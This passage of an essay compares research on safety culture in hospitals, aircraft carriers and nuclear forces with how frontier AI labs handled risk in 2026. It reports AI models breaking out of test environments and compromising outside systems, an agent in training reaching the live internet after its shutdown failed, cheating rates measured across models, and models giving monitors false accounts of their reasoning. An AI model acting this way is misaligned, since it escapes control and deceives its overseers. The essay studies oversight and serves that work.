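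Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, seem to have found the opposite. They surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units at ten Catholic hospitals about habits such as discussing errors and questioning assumptions. Units with more of these habits reported fewer errors over the next six months, especially where nurses trusted their manager. Vogus and Sutcliffe say that most studies agree with theirs, and that earlier research had linked the same habits to fewer patient falls, so fewer reports probably meant safer care.

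Their data also partly support Edmondson. Among units with similar habits and staffing, reported errors were about 22 percent higher for each additional point of nurses' trust in the manager, measured on a seven-point scale. Both studies can be right if good habits reduce *E* while trust in the manager raises *q*. Incident counts at an AI lab would be ambiguous in the same way, so a lab that published very few incidents might be safe, or its staff might be afraid to report them.

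Neither study measured anyone's sense of mission, but Edmondson's is still relevant. Nurses in all eight units presumably cared about their patients, and the units belonged to only two hospitals, yet detected errors varied tenfold. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that openness depends more on the small group and its managers than on the culture of the whole organization. A shared purpose across a hospital evidently does not make it safe to admit a mistake in every unit.

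### Can shared commitment make a dangerous system reliable?

Starting in the mid-1980s, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organizational researcher Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organizations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. These organizations included air traffic control, a Californian power company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers, where very young crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. The researchers concluded that these organizations had leaders who put safety first, staff who checked one another's work, and a strong shared culture. They also found that in an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank.

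Researchers in this school, known as high-reliability theory, often cite a story from the carrier *Carl Vinson*. A sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Commanders sent all airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found it. The next day they honored the sailor at a ceremony, treating his report as a service to the mission even though his mistake had disrupted it.

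The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that commitment cannot solve the basic problem. In some systems, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee. Perrow called this interactive complexity and thought it required people on the spot who were free to improvise. In some systems, trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He called this tight coupling and thought it required central control and fixed procedures. A system with both properties needs operators who obey and improvise at the same time. Perrow thought no organization could manage this for long, so serious accidents in such systems were rare but inevitable. His main example was Three Mile Island.

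The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, thought a strong culture could avoid the dilemma. If everyone has absorbed the same assumptions, people can act on their own and still do what central leaders would have wanted. Commitment is therefore essential to his version of high-reliability theory, because it coordinates people without orders.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear forces during the Cold War. If discipline, money, backup systems and intense training could prevent dangerous errors anywhere, they should have done so there. Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm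 into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Without the alarm, which was itself a safety measure, there would have been no danger.

Sagan also thought that strong socialization could hide mistakes, because it encourages secrecy, contempt for outside experts and a wish to protect the institution's reputation. In the same crisis, officers at a Montana missile base who were eager to be ready rigged the controls so that they could launch missiles without the usual safeguards. According to Sagan, someone later altered the evidence to keep superiors from finding out. In a way, the shared assumptions Weick described worked, since the officers did what they thought the mission required, but those assumptions did not include reporting what they had done.

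La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described how some organizations worked and had never promised that accidents could not happen. The dispute is hard to settle with evidence. No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which one side can credit to good organization and the other to luck. High-reliability theorists can respond to any accident by saying the organization was not reliable enough, and where there had been no accident, Perrow could say that not enough time had passed.

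Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable looks too strong even for Three Mile Island, where an engineer had described the operators' mistake in writing a year earlier. High-reliability theory is weakened by its reliance on organizations chosen for their success. Carrier crews also practice the same landing thousands of times, and few dangerous technologies allow that. Sagan's narrower point, that devotion can conceal errors, holds up best against these objections, because he found such concealment in an organization that met most of the theory's conditions.

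### From zoos and hospitals to rare catastrophes

Research on openness probably carries over to AI labs better than research on error rates. An engineer deciding whether to mention a strange test result may fear looking foolish or annoying a boss, much as a nurse might when deciding whether to mention a wrong dose. But a hospital has hundreds of errors to learn from, while a lab that fears a single catastrophe has no past cases and must learn from near misses that may not resemble it.

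Averages also matter less when one event can be ruinous. A correlation of .19 describes a slight tendency among thousands of employees, but five people whom no survey has covered may decide whether to release a dangerous system. A small improvement in everyone's honesty might also change little. If each of 100 employees independently has a 1.2 percent chance of concealing a serious warning, the chance that at least one will is about 70 percent. Lowering each person's chance to 1 percent reduces the overall chance only to about 63 percent.

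### What seems to decide the effect

Whether a mission helps safety seems to depend partly on what the belief is about. The same mission statement can say "this technology could kill people" and "our organization has to win," and staff may sincerely believe both, but the first belief gives them a reason to run another test and the second a reason to skip it. The officers in Montana and the staff of Naval Reactors were both devoted to national defense, but Rickover had also taught the Naval Reactors staff to expect problems with their own machines.

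It also matters whether the group treats raising doubts as serving the mission. Leaders on the *Carl Vinson* showed the crew that it did by rewarding the sailor, even though operations suffered. Just saying that doubts are welcome is easier and may do harm. Edmondson warned that if leaders invite staff to speak and don't mean it, they can silence them more effectively than an openly authoritarian boss would.

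The last variable is who has the authority to say no. Wellman and colleagues' experiments suggest that objecting does less harm to the person who objects when it is part of their job, as it is for engineers at Naval Reactors. Authority also reduces the amount of courage a group needs. Suppose ten engineers notice a fault before a launch, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of objecting. If any one of them can stop the launch, there is about an 89 percent chance that it will be stopped.

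| Rule for stopping the launch | Each engineer's chance of objecting | Chance that the launch stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one objection is enough | 20% | 89% |
| At least five must object | 20% | 3% |
| At least five must object | 40% | 37% |

Engineers who can each veto a launch stop an unsafe one far more often than engineers who are twice as likely to object but have to persuade their managers. The veto would be less effective in a close-knit group, where engineers may all keep quiet for the same reason. It would also block some safe launches. If each of ten engineers independently had a 2 percent chance of objecting to a safe launch, the rule would stop 18 percent of safe launches, which people who see their mission as urgent might find hard to accept.

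## AI labs' safety record, and safeguards that do not depend on belief

The usual argument for skipping a safety test at a frontier AI lab is about competitors, and many people there accept it even though they think the technology could be disastrous. Several situations in 2026 showed how the labs act when caution puts them at a disadvantage.

### The argument that careful builders should lead

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

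1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one lab builds it.
2. The outcome will be safer if careful builders are at the front.
3. So a careful lab should race to stay at the front.

Some evidence supports the first premise. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude after the company refused, on safety grounds, to accept the department's terms. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but its deal gave the military another supplier.

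The leading lab in research is harder to replace than a supplier, so even if it stops alone, it delays progress at the frontier. If its nearest rival is four months behind, new advances arrive about four months later. The delay may be longer if the rival was hurrying mainly to catch up. If all the leading labs stop together, the first premise is false for as long as they keep to the agreement and nobody else catches up.

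The labs reply that no such agreement exists. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* quotes Anthropic as writing that without global coordination, companies must make safety decisions "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures". Amodei has called for binding regulation, which is consistent with this reply, because a lab that races only to keep up with others should welcome a rule that slows everyone. A lab's lobbying on particular bills is therefore a better test of its sincerity than its essays.

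The second premise is partly right, because a leading lab can set an example. Anthropic published a policy for handling catastrophic risks in 2023, and twelve companies had similar documents within about two years. But a bad example spreads too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors', so one lab can use another's looser rules to justify loosening its own.

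Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because another fast competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose a catastrophe is 5 percent likely if a careful lab leads and 10 percent likely if a careless one does. Suppose also that by racing, the careful lab raises its chance of leading from 20 to 50 percent. This lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. But if the extra hurry adds 2 points whoever leads, racing makes the world less safe. In general, racing helps only if

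$$(p_1-p_0)(r-c)>h$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the careful lab's chances of leading with and without racing, *r* and *c* are the risks under a careless and a careful leader, and *h* is the extra risk from hurry. Nobody knows these numbers, and each lab has a motive to overestimate $r-c$, the gap between its rivals' carelessness and its own care. If three labs each think they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong.

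*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a rival met this description, at the moment when it had the most to lose by admitting it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

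In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to target it.

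OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and estimates that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company with no interest in safety would probably have looked for a cheaper response. But the pause followed a break-in at another business, which exposes any company to lawsuits and regulators, whether or not its staff believe in a mission.

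Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some evaluations, but argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

OpenAI had once made a stronger promise in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy. If a model reached the top risk level, Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a matching standard, Fortune (2026) reported. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached that level in hacking. On September 1, it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

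This may have been within the rule, since OpenAI had by then specified stricter safeguards. But OpenAI had written the rule, was judging its own compliance and was rewriting the policy at the same time. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether it had kept its promise or interpreted it to suit itself.

The second pause followed a failure of the new safeguards. On September 20 an AI agent in training, which was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The procedure OpenAI had announced a month earlier required staff to stop the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

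OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It admitted in its report that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI resumed work on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

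In November OpenAI published stricter rules in response to an accident of its own. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

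In late September OpenAI also dropped a planned release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) adds that the company's researchers had reportedly raised the concerns. Dropping a product is stronger evidence of restraint than briefly pausing training, because it costs revenue. Still, a model that might attack other people's computers is a commercial danger as well as a moral one. A lawful, profitable model that was dangerous only in the long run would be a clearer test of commitment to the mission.

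### Staff who object and staff who leave

Some employees decided in 2026 that their companies were not being careful enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune, that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Fortune (2026), another researcher said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The point about competitors repeats the argument for careful builders, but here it explains why people continue with work that worries them.

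David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed. The pauses support this reply, but they don't refute Robinson, because a company can respond well to an accident after ignoring the people who could have prevented it. The dropped release suggests that OpenAI listened to at least some of its researchers before anything went wrong.

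A resignation on principle is good evidence of the person's convictions, and some evidence that the company does not share them or does not act on them. It can also weaken the company's safeguards. In the earlier example, ten engineers could each stop a launch, and there was an 89 percent chance that at least one would object to a fault. If five resign and nobody replaces them, the chance falls to 67 percent. In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. His advice makes sense if those who stay cannot stop a launch, or if the resignations lead a government to act.

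Many employees who worry about safety have stayed at the labs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

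People who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than their colleagues, and two dozen sources can't show what thousands of employees think. But Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making AI behave as intended, also posted in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". People at these labs who believe in the mission are evidently also quite afraid, which is healthier than the reactor industry's confidence before Three Mile Island.

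OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also rejected the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company. This matters because a lab that reviews only its releases will miss what its strongest models are doing internally, and Anthropic was already using the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other internal work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

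### Promises to pause, alone or together

Labs' safety policies usually include a promise to stop development if safeguards fall behind, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

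This follows from the argument for careful builders and shows its main weakness. A lab that restrains itself only when its rivals do is no more restrained than the least careful of them. But a promise the company did not intend to keep would have been worse, because governments might have relied on it.

OpenAI's experience later that year is evidence against the fear that a lab will fall behind if it stops alone. It paused twice, for about two weeks each time, and in November its unreleased models were still advancing fast enough to shock researchers. This is little evidence of how far a year-long pause would set a lab back, but a lab could at least promise to stop alone for a few weeks.

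The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision to drop the commitment. Within a week, over 1,000 people had signed, including both safety researchers and accelerationists. The signatures show how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the dropped commitment is better evidence of its conduct.

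Both companies now say they would slow down together. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at an OpenAI staff meeting in September, though agreement with rivals might be difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while, according to Mills. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that the limits would restrict how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have backed the idea and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

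Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

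That last objection is serious because a badly chosen limit could lead labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, one of the training methods they find hardest to control. Mills reported that it worries insiders because models learn to cheat for rewards, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Kaplan did more than object, since publishing comparable figures is a step toward an agreement. But a conditional promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals accept, and neither company has bound itself to a limit.

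### Ratings of labs and tests of models

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have improved greatly by copying one another.

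| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance, which includes risk culture, audit and board oversight, had the widest gap between the median score and the score for the best practices combined. Companies don't need new science to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps, including pausing development.

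Some of this vagueness is probably deliberate. A lawyer told TechCrunch, as ZURB recounts, that a company that breaks a very specific promise may face a claim for deceptive marketing. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues. Such fines give companies a reason both to keep their promises and to promise less.

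The scores measure what companies have written, not what they do, and the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Other ratings give different results. In one that Axios summarized, Anthropic and OpenAI got As and Bs for risk assessment, information sharing, and governance and accountability. Both companies and Google DeepMind were far ahead of companies such as Meta and xAI. ZURB reports that when Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs' published plans for containing an escaped model, OpenAI led with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described how. Anthropic, which ranked first in the SaferAI rating, tied with Meta for the lowest score.

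The evidence suggests that a lab's culture can't be inferred from its models' behavior. Gray Swan, a security startup, tested how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) gave these rates in early December.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
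| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of the two Google models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, which lab culture alone can't explain. The models' training and abilities may account for much of the difference, or Google may have taken more care with one than the other. The model that cheated least came from OpenAI, two months after Robinson called the culture there broken. A low rate in 25 scenarios is limited evidence about behavior elsewhere, especially since Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes gave monitors a false account of their reasoning.

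### Safeguards that work whether or not staff believe

If neither a lab's mission nor its models' test scores can guarantee its conduct, it makes sense to look for safeguards that would restrain the people running it whether or not they believe in its mission. Most such safeguards exist somewhere in a weak form.

One safeguard is a safety authority outside the product line. In Naval Reactors, engineers who don't report to anyone with a deadline decide whether to waive a safety requirement. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders reject the recommendations of a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The company has since been revising the framework. California requires large developers to publish how they govern these risks, but not to give anyone a veto.

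A real veto would delay some models that turned out to be safe. It could also become a formality if the person who holds it depends on product executives for a budget or a promotion. In February 2026 OpenAI dismantled the team it had created to help ensure that AGI benefits humanity, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The work may have continued elsewhere in the company, but a body that executives can dissolve at will is not independent of them. Outsiders could judge a safety authority better if the lab published how often the authority refused permission and how often someone overruled it.

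The burden of proof should fall on those who want to proceed. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers had to show that flying was unsafe, when their managers should have had to show that it was safe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden in the right place, because staff must stop a suspicious run unless they can clear it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and recommends that the company require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

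These are company rules, which the company can change. The MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Senate, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Either arrangement would be expensive, because computers would sit idle and products would be late. Following the rule becomes a formality if nobody has defined what counts as proof. A lab that has promised only to keep risk "acceptable" can accept almost any evidence, and after several approvals without an accident, reviewers may start to treat the last approval as proof for the next.

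**Safety cases that outsiders review.** A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An AI developer might argue that its model can't do serious harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its September breach shows why outside review would be useful. The company's case depended on network restrictions and monitoring, and an outside reviewer could have insisted on testing what would happen if both failed.

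Companies can comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Neither that law nor California's requires companies to get an outside reviewer's consent before training a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under both laws, and says these assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models used internally.

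Outside review takes time, exposes trade secrets and needs experts the labs also want to hire. It can also fail completely. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people, although its safety case was recent. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared and checked the case had treated it as paperwork, because nearly everyone assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. Paying reviewers for each serious flaw they find, or letting a regulator choose them, would give them a reason to read more skeptically.

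**Protection for whistleblowers.** California's law bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to manage the most serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices something alarming may not qualify. Companies can also use money to keep employees quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

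A company that protects employees who report concerns gives up some secrecy and will have to investigate some reports that turn out to be mistaken or spiteful. The reporting channel becomes a formality if employees receive a polite reply and nothing changes. Many people spoke to Mills anonymously, which suggests that they did not expect internal complaints to be enough. A direct route to a regulator with technical staff would help, because a frightened employee could get a competent answer without going to the press.

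**Peer inspection.** Nuclear utilities inspect one another's reactors because an accident at one plant can close them all. AI labs have a similar interest in each other's safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Felstead proposes that labs also share reports of incidents and near misses, and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. All of this is voluntary, and the labs have published few details about the information they already exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

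American competition law is one obstacle to cooperation on safety. If rivals agree to pause, a court might treat that as an illegal restriction of output, and Felstead argues that the mere possibility can deter them. Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed. Trade secrets are another obstacle, and a bigger one than for electric utilities, which mostly served separate regions when they began their inspections. Labs compete for the same customers and researchers. They might also go easy on a rival that will soon inspect them, or agree on a standard that they all already meet. The Peach Bottom reactor improved only after a federal regulator shut it down, and AI labs may also need a regulator to force them to improve.

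The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If models keep improving at the pace METR has measured, the length of task they can complete would double almost five times in those 18 months.

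The government would have to pay evaluators who could earn far more at the labs, and keep spies from stealing what they learned. Evaluators who spend years at one lab may also come to share its assumptions. The American nuclear regulator rotates the resident inspectors at nuclear plants partly for this reason, but it still missed the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. An engineer warned of the danger a year before the Three Mile Island accident, but no one acted on the warning in time. The draft would let the government block a dangerous model. The government could find it difficult to use that power for the first time, particularly against a company whose models it relies on.
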